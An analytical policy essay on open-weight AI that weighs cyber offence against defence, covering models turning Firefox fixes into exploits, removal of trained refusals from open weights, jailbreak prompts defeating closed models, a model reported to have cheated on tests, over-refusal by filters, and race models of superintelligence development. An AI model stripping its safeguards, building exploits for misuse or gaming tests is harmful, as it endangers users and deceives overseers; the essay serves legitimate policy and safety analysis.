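This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model under their own control, but much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because only the defenders used an open model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the intruders as OpenAI's own agents, which the company had been evaluating. Hugging Face, which did not know this when it published its account, wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, according to Fortune's *Hugging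 Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

A closed developer can solve part of the problem by giving known defenders fewer restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Registration would have helped Hugging Face if it had signed up before the attack. It helps a small company less if the company hasn't registered by the time it finds an intruder in its network, and it doesn't help a company that is not allowed to send its logs outside. Tighter filters make the problem worse for defenders. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that a new filter on its Claude Fable 5 model flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

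Closed access has worked very well for the defenders who had it when they were finding flaws rather than investigating a break-in. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both the models and its own improved techniques for directing them. Mozilla later signed the letter, but it made these repairs with a model that attackers could not download.

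Open models find flaws too. Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own count, its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of which the company rates as high or critical. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, a developer that chooses which defenders can use its model will miss some who need help, and they can use an open model without asking permission.

Epoch AI's study of October 2026 gives the clearest evidence for the other side. Firefox is open source, so its security fixes appear in the public code before the update reaches users. In the meantime, anyone can read a fix and work out which flaw it repairs. Epoch gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, a version of the browser and the public code changes made since. The model had to identify the security fixes and build a working attack on the version that people were still using.

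GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read a file on a user's computer and required the user only to open a web page. Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per version, and the model needed 12 to 48 hours, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

The result has limits. Every attack also relied on another, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in the version of 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Breaking into Mozilla's browser cost about as much as a laptop, but a similar attempt on Google's Chrome by the same attacker, using the same model, cost about $100,000 and failed.

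Anthropic had run a related test on its closed model Mythos Preview, which turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working attacks. Comparing the two results does not show that GLM-5.3 is the stronger model, because Anthropic counted successes fix by fix, whereas GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes for a version and needed only one combination that worked.

Epoch's study did not include defenders, so it cannot show which side gains more overall. But it weakens the argument from software. Disclosure favours defenders when the fix reaches users before attackers can exploit what was disclosed. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. If a model can develop an exploit from the code change alone in a day or two, keeping the report private protects those people much less. Mozilla can respond by delivering fixes to users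 sooner after publishing them, as Epoch recommends.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, arguing in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right, but about different defenders. A company that writes its own software and updates it automatically has a good chance of gaining more from an open model than its attackers do. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff gains little from it directly, while its attackers gain the whole capability. On the present evidence, the letter's first premise holds for organisations like Mozilla but not for many others.

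### Does open scrutiny make safeguards better?

The argument from open-source software applies less well to safeguards. Users of ordinary software want a flaw fixed because it exposes them to attack, but someone who wants to misuse a model does not want a better safeguard. If outside researchers find a weakness in a model's refusals and the developer trains an improved version, honest users can switch to it, but the misuser keeps the old copy.

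Attackers can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A developer who publishes weights gives up the filters and monitoring of a hosted service, and people with the weights can also remove most of the refusals trained into the model. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. Such versions are easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under the usual name for them, though many of these are variants of the same models and many are weak.

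Safeguards on closed models fail too. The research organisation Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported. But the developer of a closed model can repair the weakness for everyone at once and can see some of the misuse, which nobody can do for a copy that runs on someone else's computer. Anthropic, for example, found accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

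Removable safeguards also change what a developer's safety tests can establish. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage. It still refused most of them when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known prompts for talking models out of refusing. But when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building attacks on real software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them.

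Other testers had similar results. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or sensitive biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

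All these tests used the model as its developer released it. CAISI did not test a version without the trained refusals, so it describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A high refusal rate for a closed model is evidence of what the public can do with it, although a determined person may find a way around the refusals. For an open-weight model, a high refusal rate is evidence about ordinary users but almost no evidence about an attacker willing to make some effort.

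A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, and state which kind of attacker the test represents. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in a test of practical problem-solving in biology. Existing open-weight models did about as well, which matters for the marginal risk.

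A high score on a capability test may also overstate the threat to a company's private software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. That kind of recall helps with famous programs but much less with private software.

Outside scrutiny improves some protections. AISI says that some of its safety research needs access to weights. The French company Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules its user writes. These tools help a school or a bank that wants safeguards on its chatbot. The letter's second premise is right about such operators, but Amodei's worry is about people who don't want safeguards, and better ones make very little difference to them once the weights are public.

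### The defenders' window

When a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, defenders have some time before everyone can get it. Delaying the release of weights gives them this defenders' window. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills and treats it as such a window.

Whether that is enough depends on how long the defence takes. If defenders need *b* months to build it and *i* months to install it, and the window lasts *w* months, then attackers with the open model have

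*b* + *i* − *w* months

in which the target is still exposed. A negative result means that the defence was ready in time. The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the same window can work out.

| What needs protecting | Build (months) | Install (months) | Exposed with a 5-month window | Exposed with no window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 months |
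| Old hospital equipment | 1 | 18 | 14 months | 19 months |
| People, by a vaccine against one new pathogen | 12 | 12 | 19 months | 24 months |

If a developer publishes five months early and so removes the window, browser users lose a month and a half of safety, and the hospital loses the full five months. Early release therefore does the most harm where the defence is slow. So a short delay can be well worth having even if most hospitals are still unprotected when it ends, because it shortens their exposure by months. Faster installation also shortens exposure, and it continues to help after the model is public.

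The formula assumes that defenders start work on the first day, which they can do only if somebody tells them about the capability and gives them access to it. It also assumes that the work ends, but companies keep writing new software, and a stronger model will find flaws that the last one missed. In September 2026, jyn expected an open model as strong as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within a year, and argued that governments should spend that time installing fixes, since finding flaws had become easy.

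Each fix also opens a much shorter window, between its publication and its installation, when attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. This used to take a specialist so long that most users had updated by the time an attack was ready. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has mostly removed this protection. Anthropic used closed models, and Epoch's test of GLM-5.3 suggests the same is true of open ones, at least for Firefox.

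### Why biology is different

Amodei's main example of a field that favours attackers is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. By the formula above, a five-month window would make little difference if the defence takes two years.

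The window may be worth even less than that against a biological attack. A software company with early access can look for flaws and repair them before attackers find them, but defenders cannot prepare a vaccine against each of the many pathogens an attacker could choose. Much of the work on a vaccine may begin only once they know which pathogen they are facing. They could use the window for general protection that would work against an unforeseen pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of masks, but these are also slow to put in place.

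The evidence on what attackers gain is weaker for biology than for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. According to Zhang, the best models in OpenAI's 2025 test came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. That is worrying, but an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as knowledge. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from the lag it found for hacking.

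Few people are likely to attempt a biological attack, since most criminals want money and a pandemic would not bring them any. That makes an attack less likely in any given month, but it does not help defenders once somebody tries, and one success could do more harm than many thousands of break-ins. Amodei says only that he worries about this asymmetry, and he accepts that testing should decide whether a particular model creates it.

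A developer cannot publish a model's skill at repairing browsers without also publishing any knowledge it contains about biological viruses, because both are in the same weights. A model could therefore help defenders of software a great deal and still be too dangerous to publish because of what it adds in biology. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may make open weights safer. If such methods let a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out of the published weights, an attacker who removed the model's refusals would still not get that knowledge from it. Until then, developers may have to decide whether to publish a whole model based on the field in which defence is slowest.

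## Whether openness speeds up AI, and for whom that is good

Publishing AI work can change how soon more advanced AI arrives, as well as who gets to use existing AI. Whether faster progress would be good is a separate question from whether openness causes it, and the answer depends partly on how much one cares about people who have not been born yet.

### What sharing adds and what it takes away

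A new training method can be expensive to discover but cost almost nothing to copy. Once a laboratory publishes it, every other laboratory can use it without spending money to rediscover it. Bostrom adds that full openness would spare inventors the "patent thickets", the overlapping patents they must deal with before they can sell a product.

Openness may mean that some products are never invented. Bostrom traces this worry to a 1942 work by the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A monopoly keeps prices high, so fewer people use its product, but the hope of monopoly profits is also a reason to invent the product. Kenneth Arrow made the related point in 1962 that a firm without market power can't capture the value of its own ideas.

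Suppose a method would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of ten laboratories. Together they would gain $300 million, so somebody should develop it. But a laboratory that has to publish the method at once gains only its own $30 million, so it won't start. If it can keep the method secret and license it to the other nine for $15 million each, it gains $165 million and goes ahead.

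### Reasons to invent that survive openness

Firms also have reasons to invent that don't depend on keeping the result to themselves, and Bostrom lists several. A laboratory that does its own research gets better at understanding and applying other people's. Copying takes time, so the originator has a head start even if it hides nothing. Some firms sell a product that people want more of when the invention is free, as when a software company gives away a program and charges for support. Researchers also publish to build a reputation, which matters most to able young people with little else to show an employer.

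How strong these reasons are depends on what the developer makes public. Rivals that read about a training method still have to make it work, which may take months, but they can download published weights and offer the same model to customers that day. A developer that publishes weights therefore has almost no head start and needs one of the other reasons to do so.

Bostrom could not say whether a rule pushing every developer towards openness would speed up progress or slow it down. He added that people could still be better off if progress slowed slightly, because they would get existing products more cheaply, but that if it slowed a lot, the lost inventions would eventually outweigh the savings. He was more confident that a single developer's choice to be open would speed progress up.

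### How free work can crowd out paid work

The model that made him hesitate even there is described in full by Saint-Paul (2002), in *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation*, which a journal published the following year. In it, firms hire researchers to invent new products, patent them and sell them above cost. A group of "philanthropists" also invents products but gives the designs away, so these sell at cost. The philanthropists come from outside the economy and leave no other job undone. Every new product also makes the next one cheaper to invent. It looks as if they could only help, but four things happen:

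1. Buyers move some of their spending to the free designs, which are cheaper.
2. Patented products earn less, so a new patent is worth less.
3. Firms therefore employ fewer researchers.
4. If firms drop more inventions than the philanthropists add, total invention falls.

Growth always rises at first, because the free products arrive before the loss of paid ones has built up. In the long run, free innovation can raise growth only if

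*k* + *k*<sup>−*k*/(*k* − 1)</sup> > 2,

where *k* is the price of a patented product divided by the cost of making it. If firms charge one and a half times their cost, the left side is 1.8 and growth falls. If they charge twice their cost, it is 2.25 and growth may rise. The crossover is at a markup of roughly 70%, and Saint-Paul regards markups below that as the realistic ones. A high markup helps because, in his model, firms can charge it only when their products are hard to replace, so fewer buyers switch to the free ones. In one example with a lower markup, growth of 1% a year falls by 0.38 percentage points for each unit of free research. By his equations, that unit is one philanthropist for every hundred people in the paid workforce, which makes the effect very large.

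Applying this figure to AI would be a mistake, because the model leaves out much of what openness is supposed to achieve. Saint-Paul assumes that a patented invention helps later inventors just as much as a free one. That is reasonable for patents, which have to disclose the idea, but a laboratory's secret training method doesn't help its rivals in this way. His free inventions also compete with paid ones for customers, as open weights do but a paper about training mostly doesn't. Bostrom similarly thinks a philanthropist would probably speed progress more by doing open science, at least if the work is theoretical or improves a process instead of producing a rival product.

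The effect of free innovation on growth also depends on who does it. Kiema (2005), in *Open Source Products as Nonproprietary Innovations in Endogenous Growth Theory*, rebuilt the model so that growth comes from new products replacing old ones. Free innovation by outside philanthropists still reduced growth. But when employees of the research sector made free innovations as a hobby they enjoyed, growth rose, provided that research did not need too much capital. Volunteers who write software in the evening need little capital. Frontier AI research needs enormous amounts of computing power, so the growth benefit may not extend to it.

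### What has happened since

The leading laboratories now publish less than they did when Bostrom wrote. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. One would expect something like this from Arrow's argument once the ideas became worth a lot of money.

Other firms have kept publishing weights, often because they have something else to sell. Nvidia sells chips, Meta sells advertising, and the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes the open Qwen models, rents out computing power. But their support for open models can be unreliable. In February, Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talked about had almost always been Meta's, but that over the past year they had all come from China.

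Open models have not visibly stopped closed developers from investing. Lambert thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had vastly more resources for training and research than the developers of open models, whose best models trailed by about six months. That lag gives closed developers the head start Bostrom described. Many people, including Lambert, pay for the strongest closed models. Once an open model can do a task, it does so far more cheaply, but by then closed models can do more valuable tasks. Competition from open models may even push closed developers to move faster, because their older models soon lose their value. Nobody can observe how much closed developers would have invested without open models, so the evidence does not refute Saint-Paul, but it suggests that a lag of several months protects much of the incentive to invest.

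There is also some evidence that sharing helps research. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories building on one another's published ideas, which he thinks lets them settle on common standards and spread breakthroughs faster. American researchers swap technical secrets with friends after work, so the two countries may differ less than their companies' policies suggest. Researchers in both countries used to experiment on Meta's Llama models and now tend to use Qwen. These experiments can improve later models even though they aren't run on the strongest ones.

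Still, Lambert did not see open models accelerating towards the best closed ones. His observations are good evidence that openness helps followers keep up and helps AI spread, but much weaker evidence that it makes the frontier advance faster. A hospital that wants a cheaper model benefits from the spread. How soon superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives depends mainly on the frontier. Releasing the flaw-finding model from the earlier sections would do little to hasten its arrival, because closed developers already have something better. A frontier laboratory could hasten it more by publishing a new training method.

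### Whose interests count

Bostrom thought that faster AI would probably be good on balance in the near and medium term. He expected it to improve medicine and transport, among other things, and mentioned the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. He compared job losses from AI to those from earlier automation, which hurt many workers at first but eventually made people much richer. He acknowledged that this view was an extrapolation from past technology, and he did not extend it to superintelligence.

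Whether faster AI development is good depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view, in Bostrom's sense, considers how a choice affects people who are already alive. Almost 1% of them die each year. If superintelligence could greatly reduce the death rate, tens of millions of people would lose their chance of a much longer life with every year of delay.

A time-neutral view gives equal weight to well-being whenever it occurs, including the well-being of people not yet born. On this view, the most important consideration is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Delaying AI by a year would lose very little of the well-being that could follow, while extinction would lose all of it.

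The same invented numbers illustrate the gap between the two views. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and 60 million die each year. Superintelligence would end ordinary deaths if it went well, but if it arrived today, it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year would give safety researchers time to reduce that risk. If humanity survives, it has 10,000 good years ahead, and waiting a year uses up one of them.

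Without the delay, 8 billion people each have a 90% chance of surviving, so the expected number of survivors is 7.2 billion. With it, only 7.94 billion people are still alive when superintelligence arrives, but each has a better chance of surviving. On the time-neutral view, the calculation is the same, except that 10,000 years replaces 8 billion people and 9,999 years replaces 7.94 billion.

| What a year's delay does to the risk | Expected survivors among people alive now | Expected good years for humanity |
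|---|---|---|
| Cuts it from 10% to 9.995% | 54 million fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Cuts it from 10% to 9.5% | 14 million fewer | 49 more |
| Cuts it from 10% to 9% | 25 million more | 99 more |

Waiting is better on the person-affecting view if the delay removes more than about 0.68 percentage points of risk, and on the time-neutral view if it removes more than about 0.009 percentage points. If the reduction falls between those figures, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to wait. Outside that range, both views lead to the same choice, so people don't need to settle the moral question.

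### What a year of waiting is worth

The answer then depends on how much safer an extra year before advanced AI would make the world. Bostrom expected faster development to leave less time to solve the control problem and improve the institutions that would have to cope with the result. He also thought that more openness would speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Safety researchers already tend to share their results, so they would gain less from a general move towards openness. If he is right, openness does more harm than speeding up all AI research equally would.

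Waiting also has dangers. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented could destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI itself. In this model, one should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch is larger than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble.

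Adding a background risk of 0.1% a year to the invented example raises the time-neutral threshold about tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.1 percentage points. The person-affecting threshold, which concerns people alive now, rises only from 0.68 to 0.77. So other catastrophes are a much more important reason for speed on the time-neutral view, but between 0.1 and 0.77 percentage points that view still favours waiting and the person-affecting view doesn't. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would remove those other dangers, which Bostrom did not take for granted.

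This matters less if, as Bostrom expected, a little more openness changes the pace only modestly. If a policy moves the arrival of superintelligence by a month instead of a year, about 5 million people die in the meantime instead of 60 million, and the cut in risk needed to break even also shrinks to about a twelfth. The verdict stays the same as long as safety improves steadily, but less is at stake on both sides. A month can matter a great deal and still matter less than openness's effect on the race between developers.

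### Bostrom's later case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question from only the person-affecting perspective. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33%. Both limits are of narrow use, because almost nobody has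 to choose between launching today and never launching. A gamble can also raise the average lifespan even though most people would refuse it.

He then lets people wait while safety improves. The wait that gives them the most years of life, on average, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*d*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*d*<sub>0</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch were today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, they should not wait at all. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of about eight months. With a starting risk of 5%, it recommends launching at once. If safety work halves the risk each year, waiting 2.6 years is best when the starting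 risk is 20%.

The eight-month figure depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is an easy way to get an average of 40 more years of life. But because most deaths come late in life, fewer than 1% of people die in a given year, as his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. At a starting risk of 5%, the best wait under the formula is still zero. So if the risk is high and safety work makes steady progress, the case for waiting is stronger than his table suggests, even for somebody who cares only about people now alive.

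Bostrom's more elaborate versions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, centuries of extra life are worth less to them, and the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice in the same case is again to launch at once.

Among people alive today, Bostrom expects those who are old, sick or poor to gain more from an early launch of superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year and loses very little by waiting, but someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch. On Bostrom's assumptions, a government that gives extra weight to the worst off would want superintelligence sooner.

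### Replies to the surgery argument

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects mainly to what Bostrom's calculation leaves out. It counts the years and quality of people's lives but not most of what they care about, which for many includes whether humanity survives them. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, the world's population hasn't been asked, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority should have to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

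In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where several moral views share the votes. He also argued that governments already act more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. This seems right, and it matters in practice. In the middle row of the table, a year's delay reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.2% but raises humanity's expected good years by 0.5%. Someone who simply compares these percentages and gives the time-neutral view just over a quarter of the votes would choose to wait.

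Other commenters argued that the list of outcomes was incomplete. Superintelligence could leave people in a state worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used it to rule everyone else forever, and Bostrom's main calculations do not include this. Medicine might also lengthen life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that such progress would make it reasonable to wait longer.

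His practical advice is less reckless than you might expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully. Safety research should progress fastest at that point, because researchers can test the actual system. Openness may help developers reach that point sooner, but it could make the pause harder by reducing the front-runner's lead.

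## How much lead the front-runner keeps, and what it is for

The most important argument against openness in Bostrom's paper is that it shortens the lead, meaning how far ahead in time the leading developer is of its nearest rival. A developer with a long lead can stop to make its system safe and still be first, but one that is barely ahead may have to choose between being careful and being first.

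### What six months of safety work costs

When developers share the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power. More of them can then build something close to the best system, and the gap between first and second usually shrinks.

This would do little harm if developers could finish their safety work in advance. Bostrom worries that some of it may have to wait until the rest of the system exists, because the right control method may depend on the system's details. He imagines a developer that needs six more months to design, build and test its controls after the AI is otherwise ready. The table shows where the developer would then stand if its nearest rival skipped this work and kept up its pace.

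| Lead at the start | Position after six months of safety work |
|---|---|
| 3 months | The rival has had an equally capable system, without the controls, for three months |
| 6 months | The rival reaches the same capability just as the work ends |
| 12 months | The work is complete and the rival is still six months behind |

If the leader stops for nine months to do the work, which would not be unusual for a technical project, a six-month lead is too short and a twelve-month lead shrinks to three months. If the rival also stops for six months, either lead is enough. So the leader has to worry mainly about its least careful rival.

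Making a system safer may also make it weaker. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Suppose that AI systems become ten times as effective each year (an invented figure). A hundredfold handicap then sets the leader back two years, and a twofold handicap sets it back a little under four months. A developer with a twelve-month lead could accept both the six-month pause and the twofold handicap without falling behind. With a six-month lead, it could accept only one of them.

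Unlike a pause, a performance handicap lasts until somebody finds a better method of control. A rival with a faster, unsafe system will eventually overtake the leader, so the lead only provides time. Bostrom suggests that the leader could use that time to look for controls that reduce performance less, or to try to bring about enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the dangerous version.

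Even a developer with a twelve-month lead still has work to do once its own system is safe, because a rival may launch an unsafe one six months later. Being first protects the world only if the leader, or a government it has warned, can do something about the rival's system before it launches.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the worry about close races into a small mathematical model.

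- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

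If *µ* is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If it is small, almost any team can win by taking more risk than the others.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The result is easiest to follow when every team knows everybody's capability. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only if it lowers its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, whereas it gets *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking does not pay as long as

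*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's level of safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 40%.

With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1). When *µ* is 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so at an enmity of 1 the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

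In the second version, no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so when *µ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety of 0.5. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1.

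| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this table, except that adding teams lowers it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

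The best-known result is that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption of ignorance in 2013 by arguing that researchers had no idea how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its models every week has some idea of its own capability, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. At the lower enmity, publishing every team's capability reduces the risk. But if skill matters twice as much (*µ* = 2), two teams with an enmity of 1 face a risk of 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything. The model therefore does not support a general rule that developers should hide how far along they are.

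It also doesn't settle whether developers should share their technology. Shared algorithms make teams more alike, which lowers *µ*, and may allow more teams to compete. Both effects raise the risk in most cases. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to build trust, which would lower *e*. In the first and last of the three versions, only the ratio of *µ* to *e* matters, so if sharing halves both and the number of teams stays the same, the risk doesn't change. Publishing a method openly probably narrows the gaps between teams more than it reduces hostility, while a joint project between two rivals could well reduce hostility more.

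The high percentages come from harsh assumptions and are not forecasts. Under these assumptions, the first AI decides everything, and second place has no commercial value. Each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount, although in reality customers may pay more for a system they can trust. Each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. No government makes rules, and teams cannot make agreements with each other.

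### Models in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that developers choose only once. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of a firm's full speed. Whenever the stronger firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk *λ* per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

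The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, which means letting capability advance no faster than safety. Which of these is stable depends on the risk:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is.
- In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of pacing. The upper limit is the extra profit growth one firm gets by racing when its rival will race regardless.

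In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. They set the risk at the equivalent of 0.9. Firms that start level, with safety research keeping up, would earn 0.40 by pacing and 0.34 by racing, so both prefer to pace. But against a determined racer, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

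When the firms do slow down for safety, the leader lets its rival catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader gives up its lead and the world is still safe, which Bostrom's argument does not allow for. The leader can do this because its rival also has profits to lose and will slow down once it has caught up. But if the leader is already far beyond what is safe, it keeps racing. The result also covers only two firms, and agreement among twenty would be harder.

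In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer firms can hide a new system before releasing it, the harder it is to sustain pacing. A firm that races in secret for six months, with *g* at one half, gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Knowing a rival's progress therefore helps sustain pacing, because firms can respond to one another and use what they learn to punish cheating. This is the reverse of the headline result from 2013. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. At high risk, each wants to stop only if the other does, and if they cannot monitor each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

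Other research finds that public knowledge of capabilities usually reduces risk. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The same paper describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gives a follower some of its technology in return for the follower leaving the race. Publication cannot secure this exchange, because the follower gets the technology whether or not it leaves.

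Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. He models the last stage of a race in which second place is worth almost nothing and a disaster would ruin everyone, whoever caused it. A player then faces the same danger whether they wait or go first, so even a bigger potential disaster does not deter anyone from going first.

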